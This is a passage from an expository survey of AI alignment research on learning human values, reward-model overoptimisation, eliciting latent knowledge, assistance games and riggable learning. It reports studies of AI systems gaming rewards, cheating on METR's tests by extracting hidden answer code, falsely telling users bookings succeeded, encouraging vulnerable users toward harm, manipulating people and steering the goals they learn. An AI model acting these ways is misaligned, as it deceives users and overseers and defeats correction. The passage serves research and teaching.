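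A system that sincerely tries to satisfy people's values could also exploit uncertainty about them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves a different reward. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the person's values would stay the same after this change, and assigns a 1% chance that she would then truly value the new reward. Leaving her behaviour alone scores 10 in either case. Changing it scores 9 if her values stay the same and 200 if they don't, because the new reward is very easy to satisfy. The expected score for changing it is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the agent changes her behaviour.

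### Adding assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small number of assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to learn values. People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

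Several methods show how much a reasonable assumption about human planning can achieve. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planners who look only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again. The system can infer a goal from a failed plan because its model allows for mistakes in pursuing that goal. For example, a person who walks towards a locked door without a key may still want what is behind it.

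*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people find information costly and pay attention only when it is worthwhile. By comparing behaviour in several environments, an analyst can test whether any utility and cost of attention would explain it. The test is a set of linear inequalities, and behaviour that violates them refutes the assumption. If the behaviour passes, the analyst gets a range of utilities and costs that could explain it.

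A strong enough assumption can produce a single answer. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 3 actions in each, so there are 30 unknown rewards. Her choice probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation sum to one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that an analyst who assumes the reward for one action in every situation has only 20 left to find, and can calculate them from the person's choices. The analyst must also know how the person plans, how much she discounts the future, and what she expects each action to lead to.

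Prediction error can expose assumptions that do not fit people's behaviour. If a model assumes fixed preferences and noisy rationality, and people's choices change when someone rewords the question, the model will predict badly and the designer will have a reason to revise it. But several revisions may fit those choices equally well. The designer could say that the new wording changed what people wanted, or that it led them into a mistake. An assistant would treat people differently depending on which explanation it used.

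Gorman and Armstrong give examples of the assumptions designers would need. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so designers would have to add assumptions, see what the system does, and correct it. Until the designers finished, the system would act on partly wrong values, and it might resist further corrections if it were powerful enough.

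How serious this is depends on the task. For a satnav, it is usually enough to assume that drivers want to arrive soon and safely. The assumptions matter more when a system advises people about their health, work or relationships, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Asking them provides more evidence, but the system still needs a model of how their answers relate to their values. The same is true of assistance games, in which a system treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it by interacting with them.

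Suppose the customer who takes cake on 80% of her visits also asks her assistant, every Sunday evening, to stop her buying it. A designer who trusts what people say when they are calm will conclude that buying the cake is a lapse. Another designer, who thinks people say what sounds virtuous and do what they enjoy, will conclude that the request is for show. Both can build equally accurate models of her purchases and requests, but only the first designer's assistant will try to stop her buying cake.

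## Learned reward functions with small training error and the wrong target

Companies that train language models usually assume that people are noisily rational when they choose between two answers. They fit a reward model to these choices by reducing its prediction error, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can be unsafe even when the error is low, because training pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest scores, and those scores may be mistakes.

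### From comparisons to a trained model

People first read pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model *r̂*, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict these choices. The standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r̂*(A) − *r̂*(B))))

This is the café customer's formula with *b* fixed at 1, so engineers assume the planner instead of inferring it. The training loss for one comparison is the log loss of the forecast:

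loss = −ln P(person prefers the answer she chose)

If the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 1, it predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.13 if she prefers A and 2.13 if she prefers B. When 70% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B.

Finally, engineers optimise a policy against the reward model. The policy here is the language model, which gives each possible answer a probability. In the simplest method, best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws *n* answers from the original language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, usually to maximise

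E[*r̂*(answer)] − *b* × KL[new policy ‖ original policy]

The second part penalises the policy for moving away from the original, and *b* sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r̂*/*b*) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Best-of-*n* sampling has no explicit penalty, but its divergence from the original is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 nats for *n* = 100.

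The training loss measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between answers, most of which are typical of the original language model. Optimising the language model against the reward model makes unusual answers common, and a small training loss is little evidence that the reward model scores those answers correctly.

### A tiny average error that loses everything

Suppose a language model can give 10,000 different answers to a question, all equally likely, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 9,999 of them exactly right. It gives the remaining answer, whose true value is 0, a score of 2, so its mean error is 0.0002. An engineer who checked the scores of 1,000 random answers would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

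A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer gives the worthless one every time. Its regret is 1, the largest possible. Best-of-*n* sampling optimises less thoroughly, and the result depends on *n*:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.000 | 0.980 |
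| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.094 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.632 | 0.368 |

The reward model is very useful up to about 100 draws. Further draws find few better answers and are increasingly likely to include the worthless one. Someone who watched only the average score would see steady improvement. The reward model's average error on random answers stays at 0.0002 throughout, because the model itself does not change.

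The bad answer doesn't have to be very rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the original model produces three answers 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The rarest answer is also the least acceptable, but the learned reward function scores it highest because of a spurious feature. The scores still look informative in ordinary use because they rank the two common answers correctly.

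A large error, on the other hand, can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model ranks all the answers correctly if it adds the same constant to every true value. If every score in the example were 5 points too high, the mean error would be 25,000 times as large, but the top-scoring answer would be the best one. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular answers.

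*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this distinction to define reward hacking. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In the example, the correlation is 0.998. Drawing 10,000 answers counts as reward hacking, because the average true value falls to 0.368, below the original 0.5. Drawing 1,000 does not count, although it gives a lower average true value than drawing 100.

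One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of many human-driven ones. When people drive normally, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commuting times because the two are usually correlated. When reinforcement learning maximised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes took longer than under the base policy.

### What a small error does guarantee

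A small average error does give some protection if the policy stays close enough to the original. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on answers from the original language model. In the example, ε² is 2²/10,000, or 0.0004. They prove that once *n* is large enough to find good answers, the regret of best-of-*n* sampling is at most roughly

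(a quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*) + √(*n* × ε²)

The shrinking part is the loss from not drawing a good enough answer, and the growing part is the loss from drawing answers that the reward model overrates. The growing part is 0.2 at *n* = 100 and 2 at *n* = 10,000. Nobody in the example can lose more than 1, so by then the guarantee rules nothing out. The actual losses in the table are smaller, as expected with a worst-case bound, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which regret grows at about this rate.

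They also prove a limit that applies to every method, however cleverly it uses the scores. It depends on how much a good policy differs from the original one. For each answer the good policy gives, divide the probability it assigns to that answer by the probability the original assigned. The average of these ratios is the coverage coefficient *C*. For any method, and any *C* of at least 16 that the original model allows, there are cases with a regret of at least

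¼ × √(*C* × ε²)

A policy that always gives the best of the 10,000 answers has a *C* of 10,000, so no method can guarantee a regret below 0.5. A policy that picks at random from the best 100 has a *C* of 100, which lowers that limit to 0.05, and its answers are still worth 0.995 on average. An imperfect reward model is therefore much safer to rely on if the designer will accept a very good answer instead of the best one.

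Huang and colleagues also propose a method that replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared changes in the answers' relative probabilities. In effect, the method sets a score threshold and chooses each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. Its guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible, and drawing more answers never weakens that guarantee.

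If the threshold in the example is 0.9, about 1,000 good answers exceed it by an average of 0.05, for a total of 50. The worthless answer exceeds it by 1.1, so the policy gives that answer 1.1/51.1, or 2.2%, of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 4.2%. A policy with a KL penalty is much more sensitive to the size of the penalty because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score. It gives the worthless answer 7% of the time with *b* = 0.2 and 96% of the time with *b* = 0.1.

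In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* sampling rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the accuracy of the new method levelled off. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the best size depends on ε² and *C*, which are usually unknown.

A conversation or a drive consists of many actions, and small changes to each can add up to a very different situation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the χ² penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and the bound requires a smaller penalty when the proxy and the true reward are more strongly correlated. In all of their environments, which included simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, penalising changes in the situations reached gave better true rewards than penalising changes in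 actions alone.

These guarantees assume that the errors are bounded or that their average square is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer that scores 1,000,000 once in a trillion times, and a new policy gives it once in 100,000 times but otherwise behaves identically. The new policy's average score is higher by 10, though it is no more useful. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty is very small.

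If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points in average score, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value. For example, a confident tone might raise the score of a false answer more than that of a true one.

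### Measuring overoptimisation

Nobody has a list of true values for a language model's answers, so it is hard to measure when optimisation starts to do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a "gold standard" reward model in place of people. They used it to label comparisons and trained other reward models on those labels. As they optimised policies against these proxies, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

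Collecting more comparisons delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much a policy can gain over the original from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the spread of true values, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. The derivation assumes that true values follow a bell curve and that the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of those values. If *K* grows much faster than the logarithm of *M*, the extra optimisation can bring no further gain and may start to exploit errors.

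Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could produce. The square root of the logarithm of *M* fitted the results closely, and much better than *M* or its square root. Over this range, 500 times as much data increases that quantity by only 40%. The experiment doesn't settle the exact formula, because the logarithm without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well.

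What a policy learns also depends on which mistakes its reward model makes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built from the same two families. The two reward models were equally accurate, at 79.8%, on comparisons they had not seen. A pair of larger reward models supplied the gold score. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold score did not match:

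share = 1 − (rise in gold score / rise in proxy score)

By the end of training, this share ranged from 41% to 66% across the four combinations. The gold score mostly levelled off rather than falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them factual questions and questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

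| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, so policies trained against it invented more. The Llama one gave higher scores to signs of diligence, so policies trained against it explained how to look up an answer without giving one. Neither model penalised answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but neither scored them higher than other answers, and the policies did not become more likely to give them. An accuracy of 79.8% therefore did not indicate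 whether a policy would learn to invent details or to avoid answering.

Some developers now replace the fitted reward model with a language model that marks answers against a list of criteria. One criterion might be that an answer is "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of marking to train models on medical and scientific questions, and every 20 steps they had a stronger judge mark answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

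Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick was always rewarded. For their largest model, this raised the stronger judge's late-training score on scientific questions from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, though the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a language model and makes mistakes. The two judges' scores could move apart if either judge's bias grew as the answers changed, but a constant bias would not have this effect.

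Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers and refit the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last. In the example with 10,000 answers, one round would be enough if people could tell that the worthless answer was worthless, because they would soon see it and give it a low score.

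### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the people watching to be grasping the object. A reward model that predicted those people's judgements perfectly would still have scored this as a success, because the judgements themselves were wrong.

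*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose footage looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, much as an agent with a delusion box rewrites its own observations. To predict the footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering internally. The designers want to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

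The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the system represents about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

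| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, footage clear | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond visibly stolen | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a fake | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss, so the designers can't use it to tell which one they have. If the data also contain cases that fool people, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, the direct translator disagrees with 0.5% of the labels and the human simulator disagrees with none.

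Designers could install more cameras or employ more careful judges. Christiano and colleagues support such precautions but don't want to depend on them, because a system that searches through enough plans might find one that fools every sensor. They want a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. Their argument shows that ordinary training could produce the human simulator, but not that it would. Translating what the system already represents might be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning, and training might then favour translation.

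Christiano and colleagues chose the question about the diamond partly because it has a plain factual answer. It is much harder to check whether Ada would endorse her evenings on reflection. That question would have fewer easy cases with labels anyone could trust, and more cases in which her own answer was mistaken.

### Training on users' approval

Paid judges at least try to follow instructions and evaluate answers carefully. A company that trains on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gets much more data for free, but users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that harms them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests what a language model learns from such ratings. Like a recommender system that maximises clicks, the model might score higher by exploiting users than by helping them.

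The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. The simulated users talked about personal problems, asked for help with bookings, asked whether to try something harmful, or discussed politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

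When all the users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a chef who had survived an overdose, asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model encouraged him. When the booking system returned an error that users could not see, the model told them it had made the booking. The model also said less about the risks of a harmful action to users who were unsure about it, because those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated later replies more highly.

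In a more realistic version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model could see notes from earlier conversations that suggested which users these were. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model advised the independent user to look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible user that his staff and family were to blame.

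An average over all users would hardly reveal this. If the model harmed every one of the 2% of users who were vulnerable and nobody else, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) detected no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target these users.

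Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into each round, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on the standard tests. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user who wanted a film festival pass, for example, was told that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour because it could look like ordinary advice.

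The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how common it is in commercial products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, although they argue that a small minority of real people might give similar ratings. A model is less able to target paid judges, since it usually knows nothing about the individual judge. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most judges share, as the robot hand did.

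### Scoring a model that cheats

The same difficulty affects tests of what a trained model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

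The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not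 far ahead of the best existing systems.

The lowest figure also depends on METR catching the cheating, because it would count any cheating attempt it missed as a success. A model that hid all its cheating would have a detected rate of zero, the same as a model that never cheated. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

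## Objectives designed to track values instead of the error signal

Ada's assistant could improve its score by falsifying her log or by changing Ada. Researchers have proposed several objectives based on the world, or on what a person values, instead of on a record, and each prevents some kinds of cheating.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Three of Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box because it could supply whatever gave them utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then evaluates how good things are in that model. Hibbard compares this to thinking about his dogs when he can't see them. He can't hear them either, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because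 he cares about the dogs themselves, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

In symbols, the utility of a history *h* is

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*

Here *q* is the model the agent has learned, and *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent cannot observe. The agent picks the *q* that best explains its history, with a preference for shorter models. If Ada's assistant pointed its camera at a photograph that showed her painting, its model would include the photograph, so the picture would no longer raise the probability that she was painting.

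Hibbard gives an example with three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box. The hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps looking can match it every time. That visible variable departs from its usual pattern at random 1% of the time. If the agent used the box, it would miss these departures, and after 100 steps it would match the hidden variable only about 66% of the time, so it doesn't use the box.

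Hibbard supports his argument with two examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. The agent also keeps observing only because it would otherwise lose track of something. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. An assistant that was certain Ada's routine never varied would have no reason to check on her.

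The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer can only describe what the agent should look for, such as a particular man and his health. The agent must then find something in its model that fits the description, and it may find nothing or several things. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world for this to work, and his examples include people's health, company debts and crop yields. "What Ada would endorse on reflection" is much harder to match to part of a model than a crop yield is.

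The model also has to be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts this but replies that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Daniel Dewey's value-learning agents avoid a narrower kind of tampering. Suppose a device rates Ada's evenings out of 10, and the assistant could jam it so that it always showed 10. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent predicts what the device will show, so it would prefer jamming the device to giving her an evening worth 8. Dewey's observation-utility agent instead uses its current utility function to evaluate the observations it expects from each plan. Jamming the device would not change that function, so the agent gains nothing by it. But because the function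 evaluates observations, false ones could still satisfy it, as they satisfied Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. Hibbard's proposal also deals with false observations.

Neither proposal stops the assistant from changing what Ada wants. Suppose the designer's utility function gives 1 for each evening on which Ada gets what she wants. She currently gets it on 80% of evenings, and the assistant could raise that to 99% by persuading her to want only to stay in. The assistant's model would be accurate, and Ada really would be getting what she wanted.

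Hibbard's note explains why he does not take methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife if he did, and he judges that outcome by what he cares about now. Ada's assistant would need to judge her future by what Ada cares about now, which requires an objective that refers to her values without giving the assistant a reason to alter them. Alignment researchers call this a stable pointer to values. One partial measure is to get feedback about a situation from outside it, for example by asking Ada about the fixed routine before she starts it, because her answer may be less reliable once the routine has changed her.

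### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent's objective is the person's own utility, but the agent doesn't know what that utility is. It has to learn from what the person does. The standard version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of

U(outcome, *L*)

where *L* is a preference that the person knows and the agent does not. Ada's behaviour is evidence about *L*, and making it more predictable earns the assistant nothing in itself.

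This gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ada wants to see friends tonight and a 40% chance that she wants to paint. The evening she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. If the assistant guesses, the highest expected value it can achieve is 6. Interrupting her to ask lowers the value by 1, so if she answers accurately, the result is 9. An assistant that minimised prediction error might also ask, but it would meet its objective equally well if the question itself made her answer predictable.

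The same uncertainty can make an agent willing to be switched off, since a person who reaches for the switch probably has a reason. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an earlier proof that the agent has an incentive to follow a person's instructions if those instructions are optimal. It also describes cases where the agent would lack this incentive because the person is less rational or the agent starts with inaccurate beliefs. If the assistant assigns zero probability to Ada valuing time alone, nothing she does can persuade it otherwise. The assistant also needs a planner to interpret her behaviour, and it cannot determine from her behaviour which planner is right.

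Carey and Everitt construct a case in which such an agent prefers to manipulate. A person is equally likely to want action 0, 1 or 2. If the agent leaves her alone, she reports her preference accurately. If it manipulates her, she reports the next number instead, with 2 becoming 0. An agent that knows this can infer her true preference from the false report, so it loses no information by manipulating her. The agent's best policy is to manipulate her and correct for the distortion, which gives her an expected utility above 2/3, compared with exactly 2/3 from asking honestly and doing as she says.

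The danger is that the agent may be wrong about how manipulation affects her. If the distortion goes the other way, correcting for it produces the wrong action and an expected utility of −2/3, which is worse than the 0 she would get if the agent shut down. (The paper's text describes the second person as reporting accurately even when manipulated. The policy it gives for her makes sense only if she reports the previous number.)

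For example, suppose Ada can see friends, paint or go to the cinema. The right choice is worth 8 to her and a wrong one is worth 1. The assistant can flatter her before asking which she wants. She enjoys the flattery, which adds 1, but it also muddles her, and the assistant expects her to name the option after the one she wants on the list. If she does, the assistant can correct for the mistake and she gets 9. If she instead names the option before the one she wants, the correction fails and she gets 2. Asking her without flattery gets her 8, so the assistant flatters her if it is more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure of how she will respond.

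A defender of assistance games could say that Ada's utility should include her dislike of manipulation. That would fix the example if the dislike were strong enough and the assistant knew about it. But the assistant has to learn about the dislike from her behaviour, which the assistant can influence.

Carey and Everitt use a simpler example to explain what is wrong with manipulation that leads to the right result. A chatbot doesn't know whether its user wants to go on talking, and both possibilities are equally likely. One policy leaves her judgement alone and obeys her, which gives her an average utility of ½. Another manipulates her into saying the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she says. The second chatbot also shuts down whenever she would be better off without it. But if her values changed so that she wanted only for it to obey her, the second chatbot would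 give her a utility of −1, while shutting down would give her 0. She could not correct it by telling it what she wants.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which sets three conditions. The agent shuts down when the person asks. It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning she asks whenever letting it continue would be worse for her, in expectation, than stopping it. It is also cautious, meaning that her expected utility if she stopped it would be at least zero, the neutral level. The last condition prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the person's expected utility is at least zero.

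The standard covers only shutdown. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could meet it while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would still not want to stop it. Ada's assistant could likewise narrow her interests as long as it did enough good elsewhere in her life. Checking vigilance and caution exactly would require her true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisors debate an agent's plans and penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

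### Learning processes that an agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its goal while it acts can influence which goal it ends up with. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* names this problem. If an agent expects its teachers to give it new values, its current values give it a reason to influence what they teach. If Ada's answer to one question will set the assistant's goal for the year, and keeping her at home is easier than giving her a good social life, the assistant may word the question so that she chooses to stay at home.

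*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child choosing a career to show how an agent can influence the goal it is meant to learn. The child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother, learning nothing from her answer and in effect choosing the goal.

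The child will do this even when it lowers the score under both goals. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the score whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to a score of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would lead to a score of 1. But asking her scores 9 instead of 10 by a banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by a doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. For a complete history *h*, let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability that the process gives each one after *h*. The process is unriggable if

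Σ P(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*), summed over all *h*

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point the agent might have reached.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent can only find them out. If *μ* stands for a possible environment, the condition is

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all *μ*

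The agent's actions can improve its knowledge of *μ*, but they have no effect on which *R* goes with each *μ*.

Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say. If they always agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either parent. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of each goal whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right goal depends on which of them the child asks.

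An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

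Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent's instructions are to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could then write the reward itself. If the instructions instead refer to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own message gives it no information about the answer. It has to work out what would have happened if it had stayed off.

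They tested this on a small grid, with money for a banker on one square and a stethoscope for a doctor on another. Each step lowers the score by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and is undecided between the two goals until then. The counterfactual agent takes the right goal to be whatever the mother would say. The scores in the table are based on the mother's answer for both agents.

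| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its actual reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer, and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
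| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking because the answer would replace its half-and-half goal, which the money partly satisfies, with one that is harder to satisfy. In the first row, the agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because only hearing the answer changes its goal.

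Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and they lose an easy way to fix mistakes they discover later. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to modify.

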